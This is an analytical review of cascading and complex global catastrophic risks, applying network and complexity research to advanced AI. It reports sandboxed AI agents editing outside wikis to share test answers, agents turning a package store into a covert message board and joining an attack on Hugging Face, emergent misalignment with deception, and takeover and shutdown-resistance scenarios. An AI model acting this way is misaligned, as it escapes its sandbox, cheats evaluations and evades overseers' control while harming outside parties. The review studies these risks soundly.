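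The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes at random from the first network disables their partners in the second. The second network then breaks into pieces, the nodes in the smaller pieces fail, and so do their partners in the first network. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

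Two randomly connected networks that depend on each other keep a working core only if at least 2.4554/k of the nodes remain after the initial removal, where k is the average number of links per node. For a single network the threshold is 1/k, according to a 2009 preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues. With four links per node, a single network keeps a working core until about 75% of its nodes are removed, while two interdependent networks collapse after losing only 39%.

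The collapse is also more sudden in the paired networks. The working core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. In the paired networks with four links per node, the core still contains about 31% of nodes just before the threshold and none just beyond it. An operator watching the core shrink might not realize that it was close to collapse.

This result depends on the rule that a node always fails with its partner, so it may not apply to coupled networks in general. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested other rules on a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many of the grid's nodes were linked to a communication network. In two of the three versions they tested, more links made the grid more robust, because operators could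 spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. In the third, a power node shut down whenever its communication node failed, and more links made the grid weaker.

Korkali and colleagues regard the third version as unrealistic, since modern control systems usually have backup batteries. Their results also come from simulations, and the Italian blackout showed that real systems do not always meet good design standards. Still, the comparison undermines the idea that more connections always mean more danger, because a cascade can spread through a link that one side cannot work without but can be stopped by a link that carries a warning. Whether global trade or the internet makes catastrophe more likely therefore depends on what each connection does when something fails.

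### One hundred ladders

Some connections reduce small losses but make a total loss possible. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) illustrates this with 100 ladders, an example that Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow. Tying the ladders together makes each one steadier, but if one falls, they all do.

Suppose each of the owner's 100 ladders has a 1% chance of falling in a given year when untied. The owner then loses one ladder a year on average. If the falls are independent, the chance of losing all 100 in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Now suppose the owner ties the ladders together, and the whole bundle has a 0.1% chance of falling each year. The expected loss drops to 0.1 ladders a year, but the chance of losing every ladder rises to 1 in 1,000 each year, or almost 10% over a century.

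Tying the ladders together makes the average loss ten times smaller, so an owner who can buy new ones should do it. An owner who would be ruined by losing every ladder might reasonably keep them apart, and people deciding how to protect humanity from extinction are in that position.

Experience is a poor guide to which arrangement is safer. Over 20 years, the owner of the separate ladders would probably see about 20 fall, while the owner of the bundle would have a 98% chance of seeing none fall. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that standard statistical methods can severely underestimate extreme events in systems like the bundle. They add that after a crisis, people often block the particular chain of events that caused it but don't fix the underlying weakness.

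The owner could also take a middle course and tie the ladders in ten separate groups of ten. If each group had a 0.2% chance of falling in a year, the expected loss would be 0.2 ladders a year, and the chance of losing all 100 in one year would again be effectively zero. Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly recommend dividing critical infrastructure into modules, keeping backups and preserving a variety of ways to respond. This protection depends on the groups failing independently, since ten groups of ladders standing against the same weak wall could still fall together.

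### The hazards that experts expect to escalate

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, examines which hazards could set off global cascades. It starts from a list of 302 hazards that the office compiled with the International Science Council. It draws on a literature review, two expert consultations and 254 responses to a survey, in which specialists from expert groups linked to the office were asked which of these hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe and how.

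The researchers ranked hazards by how far respondents agreed, leaving out any with fewer than five responses. All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods. The other nine hazards in the top ten for agreement were volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, attacks on internet-connected devices, and environmental damage from conflict. Respondents also named climate change and AI as important omissions from the original list.

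From these hazards, Stauffer and colleagues drew ten common features:

- They grow exponentially or spread by themselves.
- They have global reach.
- They cause severe, fast-moving cascades across regions and sectors.
- They change economies and societies irreversibly.
- They overwhelm the usual capacity for response and recovery.
- They erode trust and cooperation.
- They involve uncertainty and complexity.
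- They require governments to share responsibility.
- They often have technological origins.
- Many are new, or result from continuing development.

The first and sixth features fit the cascade model well. Exponential growth means m is above 1, and a loss of trust can raise m by making people less willing to cooperate on containment. Several others describe what happens after escalation, so they are less useful for identifying a hazard before it escalates. Some features also don't apply to every hazard, since a volcanic eruption, for example, has no technological origin.

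The survey measured agreement that a hazard could escalate, not how likely it was to do so. Under its ranking, a hazard with five votes in favour and none against would come above one with 60 in favour and one against. That may help explain why algal blooms made the top ten and asteroid impacts did not. The researchers also did not check whether hazards that stay local lack the ten features, so the list is better as a set of questions for planners than as a test. It is meant to help them find "circuit-breakers", actions that slow or stop escalation.

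### Whether to study hazards one at a time

Early research on global catastrophic risk mostly studied one hazard at a time. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a review by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, gives Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples. According to the review, critics have since called this approach too simple and argued for more attention to vulnerability, response and interactions between hazards.

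Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that people face a single global catastrophic risk to which many things contribute. Separate estimates of the risks from war, disease and climate change could each look tolerable but leave out how one makes another worse. For instance, a drought might cause export bans, and the resulting hunger might contribute to a war.

The criticism is sound, but the stronger claim, that studying hazards one at a time misses *most* of the risk, is unproven. Nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from interactions, and with present methods they probably could not. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that nobody can know the full state of the global system, and that researchers need better tools for tracing complex paths to catastrophe. An account in which everything affects everything else can explain almost any disaster afterwards, which makes it hard to test. The coupled-network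 models show how much depends on the details, since changing one rule reversed the conclusion.

System-wide accounts can also be hard to act on. A health ministry is responsible for pandemics, but Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that often no one is identifiably responsible for risks arising from the whole system. Stauffer and colleagues started with hazards because once planners have chosen one, they can look for the people exposed to it and the weaknesses it would exploit.

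The power-line studies suggest a way to meet both objections. Dobson and colleagues chose one kind of failure rather than trying to model everything that affects a grid. They measured how it spread and identified conditions under which it spread further. Researchers could do the same with export bans by checking how often one country's ban led others to follow. If governments then agreed to keep grain moving during shortages, the agreement would help after a drought, a volcanic eruption or a war, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

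## How far advanced AI is a complex risk

Fisher and Sandberg's table of complex features has definite answers for climate change and pandemics but not for AI. The AI row covers only unaligned AI. Here it is beside their row for cyber risks, slightly simplified.

| Feature | Unaligned AI | Cyber risks |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | (Varies depending on scenario) | The internet; the economics of cyber actors |
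| Self-organisation | Self-improving technology; instrumental goal convergence | Technological, legal and economic responses |
| Distributed control | Software, programmers, companies, governments | Software, programmers, companies, governments |
| Sensitive dependence | Intelligence makes desired but unlikely outcomes more probable | Detection of exploits; choices about technology, security, liability and insurance |
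| Emergent order | ? | Yes |

Fisher and Sandberg list the same controllers in the rows for cyber risks and advanced AI, yet they are sure of emergent order only for cyber risks. The connectivity entries may explain why. Cyber risks spread over an existing network, whereas an AI catastrophe might involve millions of connected agents or one system in one data centre.

Two of the other AI entries seem to describe a single powerful agent. Instrumental goal convergence is the idea that systems with very different aims would seek the same means, such as money or protection from being switched off. A system could come to seek these means without interacting with others like it. The entry for sensitive dependence is also unusual. Small disturbances make weather hard to predict, but an observer can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner from almost any opening, even without being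 able to predict the moves.

The question mark could mean that Fisher and Sandberg did not know the answer, or that the answer differs between scenarios. The row also leaves out misuse and most harm through social structures. Further analysis has to specify which system might be complex: a single model, a population of agents, or the society that uses them.

### Five properties at three levels

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, find five properties of complex systems in AI: nonlinear growth, unpredictable scaling, feedback loops, cascading effects and susceptibility to catastrophic failures. In their preprint, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), they called the last of these "tail risks", meaning rare but extreme outcomes. They consider models together with their training and the settings in which people use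 them, so the list does not show which of the three is complex.

Nonlinear growth is a feature of society, specifically of the AI industry. Between 2010 and 2024, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average, which compounds to a factor of between one million and ten million over ten years. Rising investment and more efficient computing both contributed. But exponential growth is weak evidence of complexity, since savings at a fixed interest rate also grow exponentially and their balance can be calculated decades ahead. Exponential growth matters for risk mainly because it leaves people less time to react.

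Feedback loops mostly arise in society too. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into its next predictions. A second loop arises when developers train new models on internet text, which increasingly includes the output of older models, so errors could accumulate from one generation to the next. The evidence for this is mixed. Training on AI-generated data has made models worse in some circumstances, but Kolt and colleagues note in the preprint that such data was central to the development of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

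Cascading effects arise across populations of deployed systems. Companies build many products on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model adapted to different uses), so a minor defect in it can appear in all of them. An attack that works against one product may also work against others with a similar design. Strictly speaking, this is a shared weakness rather than a cascade, so cutting the links between products would not fix it. For failures that do spread between systems, Kolt and colleagues expect AI in closed or barely connected settings to pose less severe risks.

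Catastrophic failure is a property of AI and society together, and Kolt and colleagues largely infer it from the other properties. They imagine AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on, so that one malfunction has much wider consequences. They also expect commercial pressure to push AI into high-stakes uses without enough safeguards. These mechanisms are plausible, but the examples are hypothetical, so the evidence is weakest for the property that matters most to global catastrophic risk.

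Other accounts of society-wide risk also rely on scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe how AI agents trading in an electricity market could follow one another and make prices volatile, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list mass unemployment and the concentration of power as risks that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

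### Emergence and emergent capability

Unpredictable scaling is the only property on the list that belongs to the model itself. Researchers often call new abilities that appear suddenly "emergent", and Kolt and colleagues compare this sudden appearance to water freezing at a certain temperature.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this usage confuses two ideas. In complexity science, they argue, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the whole system that still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for instance, describes water through quantities such as pressure, without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, and a jump in a test score is not enough to show it. Researchers would have to look for a new kind of organisation inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues find some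 early evidence of this in work by Guth and Ménard, who saw the statistical pattern of a neural network's weights change in kind at the point where its error peaked.

An emergent capability is an ability that appears as developers scale up a model and that nobody predicted from smaller models. Emergent capabilities and emergence among agents can each occur without the other. A new model might unexpectedly be able to write dangerous malware before it has interacted with any other system, and trading programs with no new abilities might together cause a market crash. A developer could discover the malware ability by testing the model before release, but testing the trading programs one at a time might never reveal the risk of a crash.

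### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. Krakauer and colleagues recount one example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

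The following year Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps might come from the choice of measure. The test marked an answer wrong if any digit was wrong. If every answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. The last column below shows the values of p that would produce the reported scores.

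| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Digits correct, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

On these assumptions, the underlying skill improved fairly steadily. The largest model was also more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so the figures don't show how steep the rise was between them.

Other researchers questioned whether the reply explained every sudden ability. Some suggested instead that these abilities appear because larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. In practice, the jump in useful ability was real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly, because someone who needs a sum needs all of its digits. A smoother measure prevents surprise only if forecasters choose it beforehand. With digit-by-digit scores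 from the two smaller models, they might have predicted the third result, but the whole-answer scores of 1% and 8% gave them little basis for doing so.

### How predictable capabilities are now

Developers can predict one thing about a larger model quite well, which is its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

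L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other values from models they have already trained. The loss cannot fall below e, however large N and D become, while the other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

A lower loss does not show which tasks a model can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as an unsolved challenge, partly because tasks respond differently to scale. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that in its tests, knowledge did not improve with scale the way procedural skills did, even though the loss fell.

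Prediction works better under controlled conditions. In that setting, accuracy on tasks often follows a simple power law in the computing power used for training, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). But models trained with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely, because later training often draws out latent abilities. A developer that keeps its methods fixed may therefore be able to forecast how well its next model will perform, while a regulator who knows only the size of the training run may not.

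Kolt and colleagues go too far when they call specific capabilities "highly unpredictable" without saying for whom. They cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had expected to remain too difficult for AI for at least several years. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%. This shows that a distinguished outsider underestimated the rate of progress, but not what someone with OpenAI's internal results could have predicted. At least some of the uncertainty about capabilities comes from missing information, which better measurement and disclosure could supply.

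### Emergent misalignment

A model can also change in ways that nobody thought to test for. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing language model, or trained it further, on the narrow task of writing code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model then misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called "emergent misalignment". Kolt and colleagues mention malicious advice and deception among the results.

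*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training on insecure code erodes the alignment from the developer's earlier training. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one fine-tuned on insecure code. If the proposal is right, the fine-tuned model has partly lost its good behaviour without necessarily acquiring a new goal. Researchers could then look for early signs of the loss inside the model.

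This resembles a complex system in one respect, because a change in one place affected behaviour that seemed unconnected to it. But it all happens within one model, so it is not evidence that groups of agents behave in complex ways. It also makes shared foundation models harder to check. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices might alter how the model answers customers, and a test of its invoice-sorting would miss the change.

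### What happens when agents interact

The best evidence of complexity comes from populations of agents, and most of it is very recent. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit some small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments they ran in. They used the wikis to share questions and answers from a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards.

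De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 of the edits, made under 1,201 usernames. The agents largely copied what they could see. If a page took up a fifth of the wiki's list of recent edits, newcomers chose it about a fifth of the time. Each new edit put the page back at the top of the list, which made others more likely to choose it, so a few pages attracted many agents. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who either opened a new page or picked one at random from the last 100 lines of the list. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

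The crowding is emergent in the ordinary sense, since it arose from the agents' interactions without anyone planning it, and it came from a very simple rule. De Marzo and colleagues point out that copying makes such a population easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the convention for later arrivals.

A shared place to store notes can be enough to connect AI agents. In a controlled experiment, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. The instructions described the store as part of each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each held half of a single problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the other the digits of 659838 (39). The correct final answer was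 the product of the two sums, 1,326, and neither agent had the other's number.

The two agents could succeed only by finding each other's notes, and some models did so almost every time. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else, joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none. In a second version of the experiment, which a colleague built independently from a written protocol, it fell from 47 of 50 to none.

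An ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" made almost as much difference. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-6-astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs with the instruction and in only 1 of 50 without it. Both versions of the experiment gave the same figures. The agents looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and without the reminder they rarely looked again after their partners had written something.

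This is sensitive dependence, and an engineer could easily overlook it because the instruction looks like routine housekeeping. The experiment is limited, though, because the researchers designed the tasks so that the notes would be useful, and because reading a note does not prove that an agent knew someone else had written it. In one run, an agent opened a note that another had happened to save under the same name, judged the number wrong and submitted its own answer.

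Surprising behaviour of this kind may still be predictable. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. Beforehand, the researchers had asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers.

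When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same proportion, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts that accounted for the number of contacts closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points beyond which a post spread to most of the network. Using an average response instead made the forecasts inaccurate, and in one case they failed to predict a network-wide cascade. As in the simple cascade model, small errors in the estimated rate of spread matter most near a tipping point.

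These agents had no memory and answered a single yes-or-no question, so agents that plan and use tools should be much harder to forecast. But the result refutes the assumption that emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable. In practice, the difficulty may be getting the data, because Baumann and Starnini knew the whole network and could question any agent in it, which nobody can do when the agents belong to many companies.

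### The case that AI is a bounded problem

Someone could accept all this evidence and still regard AI as a bounded problem. Only a few companies train the most capable models. They rely on advanced chips from very few manufacturers, and their largest training runs need so much computing power and electricity that they are hard to hide. A government that could supervise those companies, chips and data centres might control the danger at its source, however complicated the behaviour of agents later became.

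The growth in computing power supports this argument, because fewer organisations can afford each new generation of models. But Kolt and colleagues also report that computing has become exponentially more efficient. This makes any given ability cheaper to reproduce, so in a few years many more companies may be able to afford a training run that only a few can afford today.

Kreienkamp and Pegram rate nuclear war low in complexity because it has few key decision-makers. Yet they name artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, as a complex risk alongside climate change and ecosystem collapse. If having few decision-makers is enough for a low rating, artificial general intelligence seems to merit one too, because it has few leading developers.

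One reply is that governments with nuclear weapons control more of the path to catastrophe than AI developers do. A government that owns a warhead decides whether to fire it, while a company that trains a model decides whether to release it, and its customers then decide what to ask of it and what to connect it to. Few people's choices matter during training, but those of many millions may matter after release. The reply is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

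### Open-weight models and deployed agents

Open-weight models remove that last safeguard. Anyone with suitable hardware can download their parameters, run them and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Baumann and Starnini chose Mistral 7B partly because they could fully control how it ran. Researchers could likewise study a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that someone other than its developer, Alibaba, had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The research was useful in both cases, but someone who wanted to do harm would have had the same freedom.

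A defender of the bounded view can answer that these are small models and that the most dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the leading companies' systems. This is a reasonable point about timing, because the problem stays bounded from when a leading company reaches a dangerous ability until an open-weight model matches it. That might be the period that matters most for a takeover by a newly trained system. It offers less protection against misuse, because criminals can wait for the open version.

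OpenAI was responsible for every agent in two incidents, but it did not plan or foresee what the agents did together. In one, its agents took over the German wikis. In the other, which Abrahamsson and colleagues recount, agents in other OpenAI test environments turned a shared store of software packages into a message board in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

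A risk with few decision-makers can still be complex, as with nuclear war, but a remedy is easier to agree on. OpenAI could change the conditions for all of its agents at once, without a treaty or any competitor's consent.

It would first have to notice the problem, and then act on it. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had kept the wiki incident quiet for weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost all of the agents' pages, but typically about fifteen days after they were created, and the agents had usually finished with a page in about an hour.

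Brosig's "restricted complexity", the middle ground between central control and complete disorder, describes AI better than either extreme. Within that range, a model in training at one company is close to a complicated problem, although its abilities may still surprise people. An open-weight model running as agents for millions of users is much closer to a complex one.

Developers can influence where a system falls in that range by limiting what it connects to, as the private stores did in the arithmetic experiment. But the agents in the July incident were already supposed to be isolated from one another, and they found a connection through a package store that no one had built for communication. Fisher and Sandberg's entry for connectivity may therefore depend on both what the designers intend and what the agents discover.

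## Sudden and gradual routes to an AI catastrophe

A single powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe within days, while a society full of weaker systems might take decades to reach one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, turns this contrast into two hypotheses:

- Decisive: existential risk from artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability) is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential.
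- Accumulative: existential risk from AI comes from a series of smaller, less severe disruptions that build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

The usual illustration of the decisive hypothesis is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The superintelligence might kill people to stop them switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material. The example depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system can have any final goal, however pointless.

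The accumulative hypothesis starts with harms that many researchers treat as ethical issues, such as misinformation, surveillance and job losses. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google to warn about AI, said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that the kinds of harm Gebru warns about could grow into the catastrophe Hinton fears, much as individually minor emissions add up to climate change.

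### Kasirzadeh's systems analysis

In Kasirzadeh's account, a disturbance starts in one part of a system, spreads through connections, grows through feedback and finally pushes the whole system past a tipping point. For example, a bug in one AI model might corrupt the data that other models use, causing errors in those models and then in the systems that depend on them.

On the decisive path, the disturbance comes from a single superintelligence, which modern infrastructure connects to almost every part of society. Any computing power it seizes helps it seize more, and Kasirzadeh sees no negative feedback strong enough to stop it.

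On the accumulative path, many AI systems each disturb part of the economy, politics or the military. The effects reach only some neighbouring sectors at first, but they reinforce one another where they meet. For example, a government might respond to unrest with AI surveillance, which provokes more resistance and then more surveillance, with each round leaving society less able to correct itself.

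Her main scenario, "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs.

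Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer trust what they see and hear resist efforts to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

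The scenario is a thought experiment, so its figures are not forecasts. It also ends abruptly, so the two hypotheses cannot differ simply in how fast the final collapse happens. A better test is whether the same trigger would have ruined a healthier society. If so, the years of decline were not needed for the collapse, and the risk was decisive. MISTER is not a very clean example by that test, because an attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster in any society. The case for accumulation would have been clearer with a small trigger.

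Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic example supports her claim that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of global catastrophic risk than of existential risk, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version.

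### Her recommendations

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when looking for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in a tiered framework.

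She also wants researchers to spend as much effort on how social harms compound as on how a superintelligence might fail. She argues that separate frameworks for ethical, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which harms can build up unnoticed. An international expert report summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* divides risks in a similar way, with loss of control under malfunctions and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. A regulator who followed those headings might never ask whether job losses were making loss of control more likely, and a law that applied only to single large incidents would not cover harms that build up gradually.

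### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route that needs no collapse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
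3. Institutions then have less need to keep people healthy, educated or content, and people have less power to make them do so.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy.
5. People could end up permanently without influence over their own future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages and had automated police would lose little if its citizens went on strike, though it might still keep them comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet their own needs.

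Society stops working in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but here it may keep working very well without serving people. The remedies for the two can therefore conflict. For example, backup systems that keep an automated economy running through a cyberattack would also keep it running through a general strike, making strikes less effective.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, questions the third and fifth steps. People would still own companies and land after wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few people running the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power. Extreme concentration of power is therefore presented as more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. The notes include a guess that, if developers had solved alignment, disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than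 either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A co-author of the paper gave a partial answer in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve collective action problems. Every government might prefer slower automation, for example, but fear that its rivals would not slow down. This is plausible with many competitors, but less so if a handful of leaders could agree to slow down. Most people would lose their influence either way, so the disagreement matters more for choosing remedies. Spreading ownership of AI would do much more to counter concentration of power than to stop a race that nobody controls.

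### Seven dimensions of loss of control

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares sudden and gradual loss of control on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is deliberate | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether AI does harm by succeeding or by failing | Competent | Variable |
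| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether the causes form a direct chain or interact | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Variable |

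For gradual loss of control, the table follows Chin's discussion rather than his summary table, which lists competency as "competent" and order as "first-order". "Variable" fits both better because AI systems fail in some gradual scenarios and succeed in others, and because Chin's example of a second-order effect is political breakdown after AI causes mass unemployment.

Other entries are also doubtful. "Internalised" seems wrong for sudden loss of control, because human extinction would affect people who had never built or used AI. "Linear" is hard to reconcile with Kasirzadeh's account of a superintelligence that uses each gain in computing power to get more. And many agents can act suddenly, as about 700 of OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Speed and the number of agents are better treated as separate questions.

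Chin offers a useful historical comparison for each route. For sudden loss of control, he chooses the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, but it could do little once the armed forces turned against it, and the resulting dictatorship lasted 17 years. For gradual loss of control, he chooses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which followed a years-long move to automated trading. One large sell order set off automated trading that wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares before they rebounded, all in less than half an hour.

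The Flash Crash resembles Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in having a slow build-up and a trigger, although the market recovered. The pathway Chin models for gradual loss of control has no trigger. In that model, AI displaces workers until people cannot afford basic necessities, which is closer to gradual disempowerment. Chin's category of gradual loss of control therefore covers two different dangers. Circuit-breakers that halt trading might stop a crash, but they would not help workers displaced by AI.

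### Slow dependence and a sudden takeover

Some routes combine gradual and sudden change. Suppose a country spends ten years handing its power grid, hospital supplies and parts of its defence to AI. Each step saves money and nothing goes wrong, while the staff who could run these services without AI retire. Then a new model with goals of its own takes control of all these services in a day.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state unless people manage that pressure carefully.

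The risk could grow even if AI itself became no more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that a system attempts a takeover. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, the yearly risk is 0.02%. If growing dependence on AI raises the chance of success to 50%, the yearly risk rises fiftyfold to 1%, an increase that counting attempts alone would not reveal.

Neither of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses quite fits this case. The accumulative hypothesis describes a series of disruptions, but here a series of successes led to the catastrophe. Grey and Segerie do list "enfeeblement" as an accumulative risk, which fits the retired staff but not the takeover. The decisive hypothesis describes the last day well but doesn't explain how the system got its power. The system had been given that power beforehand, much as Chile's armed forces already had weapons in September 1973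 because the state had been arming them for decades. Judged by whether a healthier society would have survived, the country's dependence on the system was a necessary cause of the catastrophe, and so was the model's misalignment.

Organisations should watch for dependence on AI before anything fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies safety engineering methods and points out that a control system can become inadequate long before an accident. It draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who criticises investigators for fixing the event that set off an accident instead of the organisation that let its controls decay. Regular audits could check whether people can still run a service without AI. Stix and colleagues add that developers and operators should give each AI system only the permissions its task requires.

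Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. This may well be true over a long enough period, since even a small yearly chance adds up. But they give no probabilities, so a government can't use their argument to judge whether it has five years or a century to prepare.

### Whether gradual harms leave time to correct course

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the objection that most work on slow routes can wait, because people could study gradual harms as they appeared, with better AI to help them. A sudden takeover, by contrast, might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it.

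Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would also fight back. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters more recently went on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička also expects countries' paths to diverge because they regulate AI and protect workers differently.

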